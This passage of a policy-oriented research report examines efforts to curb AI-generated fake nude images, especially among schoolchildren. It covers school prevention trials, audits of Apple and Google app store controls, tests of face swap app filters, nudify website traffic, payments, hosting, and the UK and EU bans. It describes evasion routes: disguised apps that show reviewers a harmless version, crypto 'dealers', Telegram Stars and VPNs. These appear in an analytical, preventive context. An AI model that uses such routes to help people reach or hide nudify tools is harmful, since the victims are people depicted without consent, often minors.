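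The Center for Democracy & Technology's 2024 surveys give a broader picture of how schools respond than a few well-publicised cases can. *New CDT Research Surfaces Widespread Tech-Powered Sexual Harassment in K-12 Public Schools* summarises them as showing that schools concentrate too much on severe consequences for pupils who share intimate images and too little on prevention and support for victims. The deterrence research recommends the reverse. Staff may not be ready to change this, since many educators know little about the risk of deepfakes, according to new Education Week survey data reported by Banerji (2026) in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared*. Schools also can't respond to incidents that nobody reports, and only 13% of the teenagers who had seen AI sexual content told Common Sense Media they would feel comfortable discussing disturbing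 examples with a school counsellor or teacher.

### School programmes that measured behaviour

Evaluations of school campaigns often measure only what pupils say they have learned. In summer 2024 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that gets child abuse images removed from the internet, ran a six-week campaign called *Think Before You Share*. It urged teenagers not to share nude pictures of themselves or others. Evaluators later showed the materials to 573 teenagers, as well as to parents and teachers, and surveyed them. About 90% of those who answered agreed that they knew it is illegal for children to send each other explicit photos. But they had just looked through the materials, and there was no comparison group. The other questions were about whether they liked the campaign and whether they would think before sharing an image in future. The answers can't show whether anyone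 shared fewer pictures, and the campaign didn't concern AI.

Better evidence comes from bullying, where researchers have run controlled studies for decades. Hannah Gaffney, David Farrington and Maria Ttofi (2019) combined 100 evaluations and found that school programmes cut bullying by about 19–20% and victimisation by about 15–16%. In a separate review, Gaffney and colleagues found that programmes against cyberbullying cut the number of pupils who did it by 10–15%. These figures rely on pupils' own reports, but the reports cover recent months rather than what pupils intend to do.

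The study closest to fake nudes is *Shifting Boundaries* (Bruce Taylor, Nan Stein and colleagues, 2013), which tested ways to reduce sexual harassment and dating violence in New York City. It randomly assigned sixth- and seventh-grade classes in 30 middle schools, about 2,600 pupils, to one of four conditions. One group received six lessons on personal boundaries and the law. A second got changes to the building: pupils marked on a map where they felt unsafe, staff moved to those spots, posters encouraged pupils to report incidents, and the school could impose a written agreement to stay away from a particular pupil. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither.

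Six months later, pupils in the schools with building changes reported less sexual violence by peers, with or without the lessons. The lessons alone did not produce a comparable reduction. However, the number of pupils reporting harassment rose, though they reported fewer incidents. Taylor and colleagues judged the increase spurious, which may be right, but an outsider should treat that judgement with care.

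The building measures are close to a textbook case of situational prevention. They put guardians where the harm happened and added a rule with a quick, small and likely consequence. The lessons on the law, which tried to change the pupils, achieved less. This approach is harder to apply to fake nudes. Staff can watch the lunch table where boys pass a phone around, but the images are made at home, where schools can't supervise.

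Nobody appears to have run such a trial for AI-made images, and one would have to be large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% of pupils to 1%, a trial would need about 2,300 pupils in each group, and perhaps twice that because pupils in the same school influence one another. *Shifting Boundaries* had 2,600 pupils across all four of its groups.

### Threats, rules and access controls

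The case against relying on criminal threats is fairly strong. Most teenagers already believe the act is illegal, offenders are unlikely to be caught, and courts act too slowly to matter to a 14-year-old. Experiments with formal prosecution suggest that it does not help young people and may do them some harm. Blocking an app does not depend on a detective or on a frightened victim's willingness to report, and it works before a picture exists. If most young makers find their tools on social media and download them from an app store, as Thorn's 24 did, a few companies control the usual route to these tools.

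Defenders of punishment can reasonably reply that the research counts against severity, not certainty. A rule that pupils have heard, a teacher who acts the same week and a consequence the boy's friends will see all have more to do with certainty. The building measures in New York worked partly in this way, and bullying programmes with firm rules have a decent record. An access control does nothing about the boy who wants revenge and will look for another tool. Claire Hammond, a senior British police officer, said in the NPCC's summary that "taking away the technology is only part of the solution".

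The two approaches also help each other. Requiring a login or a card payment adds effort and leaves a record, which makes it more likely that somebody finds out, as the Radnor boy's parents did. A free website without accounts leaves parents and schools no such record, so enforcing a school rule against fake nudes depends on the victim coming forward.

On present evidence, access controls deserve priority for curious pupils, and quick school discipline is the better tool for pupils who harass a particular person. Criminal charges make most sense for serious cases, such as Lancaster's 350 images, where the reason to charge is the harm to victims rather than any effect on other boys. This ranking relies as much on inference from bullying, burglary and drink-driving as on evidence about fake nudes. Its weakest assumption, that curious boys are the majority, depends on the answers of 24 people.

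## Tests of app store controls

Most of the 24 young people in Thorn's survey who had made a deepfake nude had downloaded an app from their phone's app store. Apple and Google, which run the stores on almost every phone in the US and Europe, have several controls that could keep young people from getting such apps. Before an app goes on sale, the store checks it against written rules. Google's rules ban apps "that claim to undress people or see through clothing", even as a prank, while Apple long relied on a general ban on "overtly sexual or pornographic material". *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, a January 2026 audit by the US watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, quotes both rules. A store can also block a search term, so that anyone who types "nudify" gets no results. Age ratings keep an app away from younger accounts. If a parent switches on parental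 approval, the child needs the parent's permission to install or buy anything. If all of these controls fail, the store can remove the app so that people who don't yet have it can't download it.

### Four accounts for a 13-year-old boy

The same group, the Tech Transparency Project, tested the controls together in *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), published on 19 October. Its researchers opened two Apple accounts and two Google accounts, all for a 13-year-old boy in the US. They turned on parental controls for one account of each pair. These controls limited the boy to apps rated for his age and required a parent account to approve every download and purchase. Neither company suggested these settings during sign-up.

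They then searched for 14 terms, downloaded the first 15 apps for each term, including advertised apps, and tested them on AI-generated photos of women who do not exist. They asked image and video apps to undress the woman, and face swap apps to put her face on a naked body.

| Search terms | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| "nudify", "undress", "deepnude", "deepfake" | Blocked | Blocked |
| "AI NSFW" | Blocked | Open |
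| "adult AI" | Open | Open |
| "face swap", "AI kiss", "AI body editor", "AI clothes", "AI try on" | Open | Open |
| "AI video generator", "AI photo to video", "AI photo editor" | Open | Open |

The open terms led to 135 apps that the group classed as nudify apps. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) reports that the Apple account without parental controls reached 61 apps and the one with them reached 24. On Google, the account without controls reached 47 and the one with them reached 51.

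Apple left nine search terms open, which gave at most 135 places in the results, and the 61 apps filled at least 45% of them. On Google, the 47 apps filled at least 31% of 150 places. A boy who searched for "AI photo editor" or "face swap" with no bad intentions would probably have seen one of these apps, while one who searched for "undress" would have had to try another term.

Parental controls cut the number of reachable apps by about 60% on Apple and not at all on Google. Small differences in search results between accounts probably explain the four extra apps on Google. The controls filter apps by age rating, which in both stores depends on what the developer reports about the app. In January, RemakeFace, a face swap app that would put a clothed woman's face on a topless body, was rated for all ages on Google but for 17 and over on Apple. DreamFace, which made a topless video from a photo,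 was rated 13 on Google and 9 on Apple. The Hungarian site Képernyőidő noted in its headline on the October audit that one app was rated for four-year-olds. A Google spokesman said in April that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings in Google's store, but that does not help if the developer's answers are wrong.

The test of parental approval was weaker than it looks, because the researchers also played the parent and approved every download that the rating allowed. The result therefore applies to a boy whose parents always agree. Some parents would refuse an app called "face swap", though few would have a reason to refuse a photo editor rated for 13-year-olds.

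Payment controls have a more serious gap. Many apps reserve their sexual features for paying users, and when the researchers bought these features with gift cards, the parent accounts received no alert. Apple said the purchases should have required approval and that it was investigating. A boy who pays with a gift card might therefore avoid the questions about money that the Radnor boy's parents asked him.

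By 28 September, Apple had removed 25 of the apps and Google had removed six, together 23% of the 135 apps. The removed apps kept working on the test phones.

The group counted apps that would show a woman in a bikini or lingerie as nudify apps, and Apple objected to that label for some editing apps. EconoTimes points out that the group did not say how many of the 135 apps could produce a fully nude picture. The test photos showed adults, so the audit doesn't establish that the apps would undress a picture of a child.

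### Ordinary apps without a filter

A face swap app can produce a fake nude without any special feature if it has no filter to block it. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) searched both app stores for "face swap" and collected 420 apps, of which 155 worked and accepted two pictures of the user's choice. They gave each of these four pairs of AI-generated pictures, with a clothed person's face in one picture and a nude body in the other. The pairs covered men and women with light and dark skin.

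| Result | Apple (85 apps) | Google (70 apps) |
|---|---|---|
| Made all four nudes | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) |
| Made some of them | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) |
| Refused all four | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) |

The difference between the stores was statistically significant. One possible cause is that Google requires apps with generative AI to block forbidden content, and Apple had no such rule at the time. Even if the rule helped, most of the Android apps still had no working filter. Different kinds of developers may also favour different stores, and a single comparison of two stores can't separate these explanations.

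The researchers could not tell from an app's store page whether it was safe. None of the descriptions mentioned nudity. Terms of service that banned harassment or explicit pictures were as common among unsafe apps as among safe ones, and neither the number of ratings on Apple nor the number of installs on Google predicted whether an app was safe. Reviewers will therefore learn little from reading an app's description and terms. They have to upload a picture and check the output, which takes little effort for one app but has to be repeated whenever the developer changes something.

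Official checks can also miss problems that testing finds. Reface, the most popular app in the sample with more than 100 million Android installs, refused three of the four pairs but accepted the one with a dark-skinned man. Google had investigated Reface after the January audit and confirmed that it complied with every policy, according to the company's lawyer. Of the 16 apps with inconsistent filters, half accepted only a picture of a dark-skinned person.

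Some apps warned users not to upload explicit pictures but completed the swap anyway. The warning trials suggest that such a notice might deter a few people, but Daffalla and colleagues rightly counted these apps as unsafe, since a user who ignores the notice meets no further obstacle. Price was a more common barrier. Of the unsafe apps, 56% charged for face swaps, compared with 30% of the safe ones, and the average price among unsafe apps was $5.47. That is real friction for a 13-year-old without a card, although developers charge only to make money.

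### Why 5.5 billion downloads do not measure misuse

The most quoted figure from the October audit, supplied by the analytics firm AppMagic, is that people have downloaded the 135 apps 5.5 billion times. That is equal to about two-thirds of the world's population, which suggests that most of those downloads have nothing to do with fake nudes.

The count covers every download of an app that can undress someone, whatever the user did with it. A person who installs three of the apps counts three times, and someone who downloaded an editor years ago to touch up holiday photos counts the same as a boy who used it on a classmate. Search terms such as "AI video generator" also bring up widely used general editing apps. The October apps average about 41 million downloads each, against 11 million for the 64 apps in the January audit, which relied more on explicit search terms. Most of the growth from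 705 million downloads in January to 5.5 billion in October therefore probably comes from broader searches. For comparison, the Android face swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested average about two million installs.

The $3.9 billion revenue figure has the same problem, and readers have misunderstood it too. It is the apps' revenue, but *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), an opinion piece by a campaigner, describes it as money that Apple and Google made. The stores take up to 30% of in-app purchases, so if the figure is what customers paid, the companies' share is at most about $1.2 billion. Nobody knows how much of that came from people paying to undress someone.

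The downloads measure how many phones have held a tool that could be used to offend. This matters for the theory of opportunity, because a boy who already has the app when the idea occurs to him can use it without searching for it, downloading it or, perhaps, paying. However, downloads are a poor measure of offences.

### From January to November 2026

Apple was removing such apps well before 2026, usually after a complaint. In one earlier case, it removed three apps only after 404 Media reporters sent it links to the apps and their advertisements. This pattern continued through the watchdog group's three audits.

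| Audit in 2026 | Searches | Apple apps found | Google apps found | Later removals (Apple, Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | "Nudify", "undress" and similar terms, plus a list from the broadcaster CNBC | 47 | 55 | 27, 31 |
| April | Seven terms, first 10 results each | 18 | 20 | 15, 7 |
| October | 14 terms, first 15 results each, on teenage accounts | 61 and 24 | 47 and 51 | 25, 6 |

The audits can't show whether the stores are getting better or worse, because the search terms, accounts and number of results all changed between them.

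In April the stores were still helping people find the apps. The Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* found that about 40% of the apps in the first ten results for the seven search terms could undress a woman or show her scantily clad. Both stores ran advertisements for such apps. When the researchers typed "AI NS", Apple's search box suggested "image to video ai nsfw", which led to more of them. The audit included 31 apps with age ratings that allowed minors.

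The April audit also contains the best evidence that pressure changes some apps without removing them. By March, DreamFace and RemakeFace no longer produced the nudes they had made in January, though both would still put a woman in a bikini. Collart, a video app, had generated a video of a woman taking off her dress in the street, but now refused the same request. The Polish developer of AI Dress Up, an app with more than 10 million downloads, replied to the researchers after the January audit and released an Android version with a stronger filter the same day.

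One app sent its pictures to xAI, the company behind Grok. The app's developer said he had not known xAI's model could produce such extreme content, and he tightened the settings. As the supplier, xAI could have cut off every app that relied on its model.

On 19 May, 55 civil society groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against both companies, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter. In March, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue had easily found nudify apps in both stores by searching for words that the apps' makers commonly use to promote them. In June, the same searches no longer returned the apps.

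In mid-July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent letters telling Apple to remove eight apps and Google five. The apps were presented mainly as face-swapping tools, according to 9to5Mac. The companies had 28 days to remove them and cut ties with the developers, according to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026). TechSpot reported that Chiu accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal deepfake pornography because they host the apps, process the payments and keep a share.

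The emphasis on payments has a legal reason. Daffalla and colleagues explain that Section 230, a US law, largely protects online platforms from liability for what their users do. The Take It Down Act's 48-hour limit applies to places where people share images, and an app store only hosts the tool that makes them. Taking a cut of the sale may be harder to defend than hosting. Pal (2026) reported in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* that Apple had removed several apps within two days of the letters.

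Apple changed its rules on 16 October, three days after the watchdog group asked it to comment on the October audit. The guidelines now name "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and require apps to prevent and remove it, and are stricter about hidden features. This brings Apple closer to Google's policy, but 59% of the face swap apps tested under that policy in the spring audit still made all four nudes.

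### June and October together

The June finding seems to contradict the October audit, in which a 13-year-old's account could reach dozens of apps. The most likely explanation is that the two tests used different search terms. By October both stores had blocked "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", so anyone searching for those words would conclude that the apps were gone, though many were only harder to find by those names. The October researchers also searched for what the apps claim to be, such as face swappers and video generators, and found them that way.

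Apps may also have come back between June and October, or new ones may have replaced those that Apple and Google removed. No one repeated the same searches month by month, so how much each explanation contributed is unknown. But the face swap audit supports the first explanation, since it found many unsafe apps in spring using only an innocent search term.

The blocks still stop people who type the most obvious word, and these are the beginners whom friction is supposed to stop. They don't stop a boy who has seen an app's name on TikTok or heard it from a friend, because he searches for the name. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Reddit users shared links to 54 commercial nudify applications, which people can follow without searching.

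Investigators then found apps that evaded the review itself. In November WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 apps and web domains, investigated with AI Forensics, a European non-profit that studies online platforms. The apps posed as language tutors, workout coaches and pet photo editors. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that each app contacted a server when it opened, and the server decided whether to show the harmless version or a deepfake generator. The researchers could not identify every condition that triggered the generator, but one was arriving from an explicit advertisement on Meta's platforms, while a reviewer who opened the app from the store saw the harmless version.

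Apple said that the apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers had later replaced the content. If that is accurate, it shows the limit of checking an app only once. 404 Media's *Apple's Huge "Dual Use" Face Swap App Problem Is Not Going Away* had already described face swap apps that looked harmless in the App Store but advertised fake nudes on Reddit, and the November network added a hidden switch to this approach.

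An audit that starts from store searches would probably miss these apps or class them as safe, so the October total may be too low as well as too broad. The figure of 400 includes both apps and websites, so it can't be added to the 135. If many users of the disguised apps arrive through ads on Meta, Meta can block that route more easily than Apple can detect the switch. Apple and Google had removed many of the apps by the time WIRED published its report.

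### Does removal reduce the number of images?

No audit shows whether removing apps reduces the number of images made. The researchers counted apps, and the number of images could fall, stay the same or rise when the number of apps falls. No one has published figures for the removed apps' downloads, revenue or active users from before a removal to after it. The audits report lifetime totals, which can't fall.

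Removing an app from a store may have only a small effect, partly because the app stays on phones that already have it. Of the 98 face swap apps whose privacy policies covered face data, 81 also processed pictures on remote servers, which can keep serving existing users after removal. This is probably why the removed apps kept working on the test phones.

After the September removals, more than a hundred of the 135 apps were still on sale, so new users could choose another. Suppose 70% of fake nudes come from store apps, which is the share of Thorn's 24 makers who had used one, and each app produces an equal number. Removing 23% of the apps would then affect 16% of fake nudes. If half of the blocked users gave up, the total would fall by 8%. If nine in ten of them switched to another app, it would fall by less than 2%. Both estimates are too high for the first weeks, when people who already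 have a removed app can still use it. They could be too low if the stores removed the few apps that most people use.

Blocking nudity on the developer's own servers has an advantage over removing the app from the store because the change reaches everyone who has the app, including people who installed it earlier. A store can demand such a filter and threaten to remove the app otherwise. Apple threatened to remove xAI's Grok, according to AppleInsider. A rule that covered every image app in the store and came with regular tests would also take away the nearest substitutes at once, although nudify websites would remain.

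The stores could find out much of what the auditors can't. They process the payments, so they know how much each app earned in the weeks before and after a removal and whether its customers then paid for a similar one. They presumably also know how many accounts typed a blocked term and what those accounts installed in the next hour. Outsiders have very little of this data. Apple does not publish install counts, and Google publishes only bands, such as "100,000+", that are too broad to show a drop.

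A fair test would not be difficult to run. Google introduced its new warning about child abuse searches in some countries and could compare them with others. An app store could likewise block a search term or remove a batch of apps in some countries, then compare installs to learn whether people install fewer such apps overall or just different ones. To count the images the apps produce, the store would need the developers' server records, which it could require as a condition of sale.

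## Measurements of nudify websites and the services behind them

Nudify websites don't need approval from Apple or Google, so the app stores' controls don't affect them. Several groups have estimated how many people use these sites. The social media analysis company Graphika made an early count, which *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett) dates to September 2023. Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 sites in July 2025 for Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and Indicator looked again at ten of the leading ones that autumn. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue surveyed 181 sites in March 2026. The latest figures come from Mantzarlis's *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, published on 2 December 2026.

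| Study | Sites | Period | Monthly traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika | 34 providers | September 2023 | 24 million visitors |
| Lakatos and Mantzarlis | 85 | 2025 | 18.5 million visitors |
| Indicator | 10 leading sites | October 2025 | 10 million visits |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | 181 | December 2025 to March 2026 | 40 million visitors |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | its 10 largest | December 2025 to February 2026 | 54 million visits |
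| Mantzarlis | 10 most visited | October 2026 | 38 million visits |

The three visitor totals fall by almost a quarter and then more than double, probably because the researchers counted different things. Each list of sites is longer than the one before, and a longer list collects more visitors even if nobody's habits change. The Institute also included face swappers, video generators, photo editors and clothes-changing tools that can undress people, and some of their visitors presumably had no interest in fake nudes. Its figures come from SimilarWeb, which models traffic instead of observing it directly and had no data for 21 of the 181 sites. Someone who uses three sites presumably counts as three visitors. The totals also leave out nudify bots on Telegram, where the Institute found at least 36.

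The counts for ten sites differ even more, because each group chose its own ten. Only Indicator compared the same ten sites over time, and they had 4% more visits in October 2025 than six months earlier. Clothoff, one of the best known, had 1.98 million visits, more than twice its monthly average for the previous winter and spring, so the other nine together probably lost visits. Displacement could explain this shift, but so could a successful advertising campaign.

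A visit also doesn't mean somebody made an image. Lakatos and Mantzarlis estimated that the sites take in up to $36 million a year, which is at most 16 cents per visitor per month. Since a single image costs about a dollar, most visitors must leave without paying. Some make free images, and others make none.

### How people reach the ten largest sites

The Institute identified the sources of the 161 million visits that the ten largest sites it studied received over three months. The last column of the table is calculated from the Institute's figures, assuming that people who now go straight to a site first found it in the same ways as other visitors.

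| Route | Visits | Share of visits | Share if direct visitors first came by another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 84.5 million | 52.5% | – |
| Search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% | 53% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% | 34% |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% | 8% |
| Display advertisements | 4.4 million | 2.7% | 6% |

A direct visit is one where the user typed the address, opened a bookmark or followed a link from a program that omits the source of the click, as many messaging apps do. If search engines and social networks blocked every route they control, they would stop at most 29% of visits at first. But a person who types an address must have learned it somewhere, and under the assumption in the last column, about 60% of visits come from people who first found the site through search or social media.

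The assumption could be too high or too low. Links passed between friends in group chats would lower the share that search engines and social networks could reach. But some visits from other websites begin with a search, since the Institute found articles listing the "best" undressing tools among the top results on Google, Bing and Yahoo. Even at 60%, the benefit would come slowly, because people who already know an address would keep using it.

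These shares also allow a better estimate of how much a warning on search results could reduce use. Suppose, as before, that a warning stops 28% of those who see it and that half of those stopped find another route. Total use would fall by 3.5% if search brings in a quarter of users, and by about 7% if it brings in 53%. Removing the sites from the results would cut use by between 12% and 26%, again assuming that half of the blocked users find another route.

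The 3.6% for social media looks too low, given that 71% of the young people in Thorn's survey who had made a deepfake nude had learned of the tool on social media. TikTok sent the ten sites only 3,812 visits in three months, although the Institute found numerous TikTok videos promoting nudify tools, a few by people who said they got free credits for each video. Someone who hears a tool's name in a video and then types it into Google counts as a search visit. YouTube sent the most visits of any social network, 1.8 million, even though its rules already forbid links to sexually explicit sites.

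Search engines have done little to keep users from finding nudify tools. When the Institute asked six chatbots for a list of nudify apps, all six refused, including Grok and DeepSeek, but an ordinary search returned links to such tools on the first page. A person's name can also lead to the tools. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. For 22 members, they found "gateway" pages that put a link to a nudify tool beside the politician's biography or portrait. Results also stayed in the search index after authorities had seized the sites behind them. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove every result for a domain as soon as it is seized.

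### Lawsuits against operators

David Chiu, the San Francisco city attorney, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024. Mantzarlis (2026) interviewed him eighteen months later for *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. By then, Chiu's office had served papers on eight defendants, two of whom had settled. It expected default judgments, which a court can grant when a defendant doesn't respond, against at least three more. Eleven of the original sites had shut down, "at least in California".

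That is a lot for one city's lawyers. But given the phrase about California, some of the sites may only block Californians, who could return with a VPN. The suit was also a year old when Indicator found that traffic to ten leading sites had risen slightly, so any loss at the closed sites did not show up in that figure.

Operators are hard to sue because they spread their businesses across countries. One of the busiest sites in the Institute's survey uses two companies, one in England and one in Belize. One collects the money and the other provides the service, while the site's terms of service invoke Estonian law. The owners of 80% of the 181 domains hide their names in the public register.

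There are also fewer operators than sites. The Institute examined 28 busy sites by hand and used shared icons to identify at least 12 groups of domains, each with a common operator. A judgment against one operator could close several sites, but if a court closes only one site, an operator with several can fall back on the others.

### Hosting and sign-in

Many nudify sites rely on a few large companies for hosting, content delivery and sign-in. In 2025 Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites that Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed, and 53 let users sign in with a Google account. By March 2026 Cloudflare served 104 of the Institute's 181 sites. Cloudflare was also the hosting provider that researchers identified most often for sites that publish the finished images, according to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites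 Running* (2026).

The Institute doesn't suggest that the providers know what these customers sell. But ignorance has become a weaker defence since July 2025, when Indicator first published its findings about them. In December 2026, Mantzarlis found that the biggest nudify sites still relied on Cloudflare and Google.

These surveys identify the services the sites use but don't test what would happen if a provider withdrew. The nearest precedent is Kiwi Farms, which kept about half its activity after Cloudflare and other firms dropped it. A nudify site might recover faster, because the Institute found that most run on standard modern software that an operator can quickly set up again with another provider. Switching providers would be much harder if Cloudflare, the domain sellers and the other hosts acted together, as the Institute recommends.

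Withdrawing Google sign-in would be a smaller obstacle. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, notes that new users need only an email address to register, so losing the Google button might delay them by a minute. It could even make them feel safer, because they could register with an invented address instead of a Google account, which often carries a person's real name. In the decision rule, the measure would add a little effort and might remove some perceived risk.

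### Card payments, cryptocurrency and Telegram Stars

Nudify sites can find other ways to take money when a payment company turns them away. The Institute found arrangements more elaborate than the card buttons that lead to cryptocurrency intermediaries. One site with more than a million visitors a month accepts 12 cryptocurrencies and recruits "dealers" through a public Google form that advertises earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. The customer pays a dealer through an ordinary app such as Venmo, Cash App or Revolut, and the dealer forwards the money to the site, presumably after taking a cut.

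At least four of the 28 sites accept Telegram Stars, the messaging service's own currency, as do most nudify bots on Telegram. People can buy Stars through Apple's and Google's app stores, so both companies process some of the payments for nudify bots even though they ban nudify apps. A parent who saw the charge would learn only that the child had bought something on Telegram, which is less information than the Radnor boy's parents had.

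Having to pay in cryptocurrency probably deters some teenagers, while paying with Telegram Stars deters hardly anyone who already has Telegram. The Institute traced how the money moves but did not measure whether fewer people pay when a site loses its card processor.

A more basic weakness is that the first image is often free. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, to avoid using a real person's photo. None rejected it because of its content. Eight began to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. A boy who wants one picture of one classmate may therefore never have to pay. Small obstacles should stop beginners first, but this one falls mainly on regular customers, who have the most reason to learn how to buy cryptocurrency.

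Refusing payments might still work indirectly. Revenue from paying customers covers the computing costs of free images, so if refusals cut that revenue deeply enough, operators would have to offer fewer free images or close. The 85 sites together earn up to $36 million a year, which averages at most about $35,000 a month per site. Small sites earn far less, so some may be vulnerable to lost revenue.

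### Advertisements and referral rewards

Meta's rules forbid advertisements for nudify tools, but they keep appearing. Indicator counted at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 tools on Facebook and Instagram in the weeks after 10 September 2025, and more than 25,000 over the year. The Institute found that advertisers had posted the same advertisement to British users more than 600 times between April and July. Meta eventually removed some of the advertisements the Institute found, but others ran for months. When the EU ban began in December 2026, Mantzarlis still found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of the large sites.

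Display advertisements brought in only 2.7% of visits, or about 6% if direct visitors first came by the same routes as other visitors, so perfect enforcement against these advertisements would directly remove little traffic. It would have a larger effect if the main result of advertising is that people learn the names of tools and look them up later.

Much of the promotion comes from users and outside promoters rather than paid advertising. Operators reward them for bringing in customers, and one site claims to have paid more than $2.6 million in commissions, at up to 40% of sales. If so, promoters brought in at least $6.5 million in sales.

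The best evidence on such rewards comes from Reddit. Medeiros and colleagues collected about 78,000 posts and comments from six forums for sexual AI content between June and November 2025, and 3,683 of them mentioned a commercial nudify app. Two-thirds of the users who mentioned one also posted a referral link, typically to earn free credits. Only one of the 3,683 posts and comments mentioned consent.

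One app, which Medeiros and colleagues call Application A, received the most mentions until October. That month, its operator changed the terms of service to allow itself to end any rewards programme and remove users' credits. Mentions then dwindled, and most of the rest were complaints about lost credits. Medeiros and colleagues see this as evidence that a provider's actions can reduce promotion.

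The case is a weaker model for regulators than it sounds. The operator made the change itself, presumably for business reasons, and some of its users moved to other apps. Reddit mentions reflect promotion as well as use, so the app may have had as many users in November as in September, with fewer of them advertising it. The data end on 21 November, a few weeks after the change, and something else could have caused the drop in mentions.

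Still, it suggests that users promoted the app largely because it paid them. A forum or payment company could remove the same incentive without the app's cooperation. Reddit could delete referral links automatically, since each contains a recognisable code. None of the ten most active promoters had lost access to any of the forums they posted in.

### Rules at model-hosting sites

Civitai's ban on models of real people in May 2025 removed a supply of ready-made files, small add-ons that teach an image generator a particular person's face and body. The Institute cites research that had found nearly 35,000 of these files available for public download, most on a few model-sharing sites. Besides the 5,000 models that users copied to Hugging Face, there is some evidence of what happened after the ban on 4chan, an anonymous forum where people exchange files and instructions for making synthetic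 intimate images.

Medeiros and colleagues analysed 282,154 posts from the forum and found that mentions of files, tools and guides rose briefly in July and August 2025. They suggest the trade may have moved there from Civitai. But their data start on 9 June, after the ban, so they have no pre-ban baseline, and their June data omit the first eight days of the month.

Individual posts are more informative. One user complained that people had to make their own files after the ban, and that he couldn't find any for two celebrities he wanted. The ban had evidently made some images harder to get, even for people who knew where to look.

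For beginners, the forum was a poor substitute for a nudify site. Only 62 of 17,702 requests for an image (about 0.4%) received one. The software that labelled the posts tends to miss things, so the true share may be higher, but hardly high enough to make asking strangers reliable. A beginner can also learn to make the images. Of 71 named users who started posting their own images during the study, 40 had earlier exchanged messages with someone who shares guides and answers questions. Those 40 may have been keen enough to learn anyway. Nearly all the other posts were anonymous, so nobody can follow the people who wrote them over time.

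Rules at one hosting site also matter less if another has none. A European watchdog found in July 2026 that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Only 3% of the tools had any moderation. This gap is more serious for beginners than the copied models, because they can use a finished tool without installing anything.

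### Age checks and national blocking

Since 25 July 2025, sites that host pornography have had to check the ages of British visitors robustly. When the Institute tested its 181 nudify sites on 1 April 2026, 163 were reachable from the UK. Of these, two verified that users were over 18, 61 asked users to click "yes" to confirm it, and 100 did not ask about age.

US age-verification laws for pornography suggest that stricter enforcement would have a limited effect. The laws eliminated only a fifth of the time people had spent on the restricted sites, and the rest continued through VPNs or moved to sites that ignored the laws. Nudify users in Britain would find a site without checks even more easily, since only two of 163 sites comply. However, heavy users accounted for most of the time spent on the pornography sites, and a 14-year-old who has never used a nudify site might give up sooner.

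Age checks are also poorly suited to this harm, because they would still admit adults, such as a man who wants revenge on a former girlfriend, even if they kept out schoolboys. A site that checks ages carefully may look legitimate while it sells something that is illegal at any age. Age checks make more sense on general image editors and video generators, which have legitimate uses for adults.

But that is where the privacy objection is strongest. To prove their age, people have to show an identity document, a face or a bank card, and most of them have done nothing wrong. A leak could connect their names to what they looked at. The risk would be worse at a nudify site, whose anonymous operator could blackmail its customers. A separate checking service that tells the site only that a user is over 18 reduces the danger, but users then have to trust that service. Medeiros and colleagues, who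 favour wider liability, warn regulators against rules that do unintended harm and give age verification as their example.

A national block on the sites themselves raises fewer privacy problems because visitors don't have to identify themselves. But visitors can also get around it with VPNs, and blocking ten domains does little against an operator with spare ones. The Institute's figures don't show why 18 of its sites were unreachable from Britain. Some may have excluded British visitors, and others may have been offline.

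### The British and European bans

Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes it a crime to provide nudification tools and requires intimate images to be removed within 48 hours of a report. Creating such an image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to, had been an offence since February under an earlier law. A few weeks after the act passed, the Institute thought it was too early to judge its effect. The ten largest sites the Institute studied had about a million visits a month from the UK in the three months before March 2026, which gives a baseline for later measurements.

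The EU's ban, an amendment to its AI Act, has applied since 2 December 2026. It prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A provider can still sell an image generator if it has adequate technical safeguards against such use, according to the European Parliament's summary of the vote, *AI Act*.

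Köver explains that the ban covers general image generators and chatbots as well as dedicated nudify tools. Under it, someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model counts as the provider of a new system and is liable for it, while the original developer is not. That could matter for the large sites, since at least two of them send users' photos to a model they label Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

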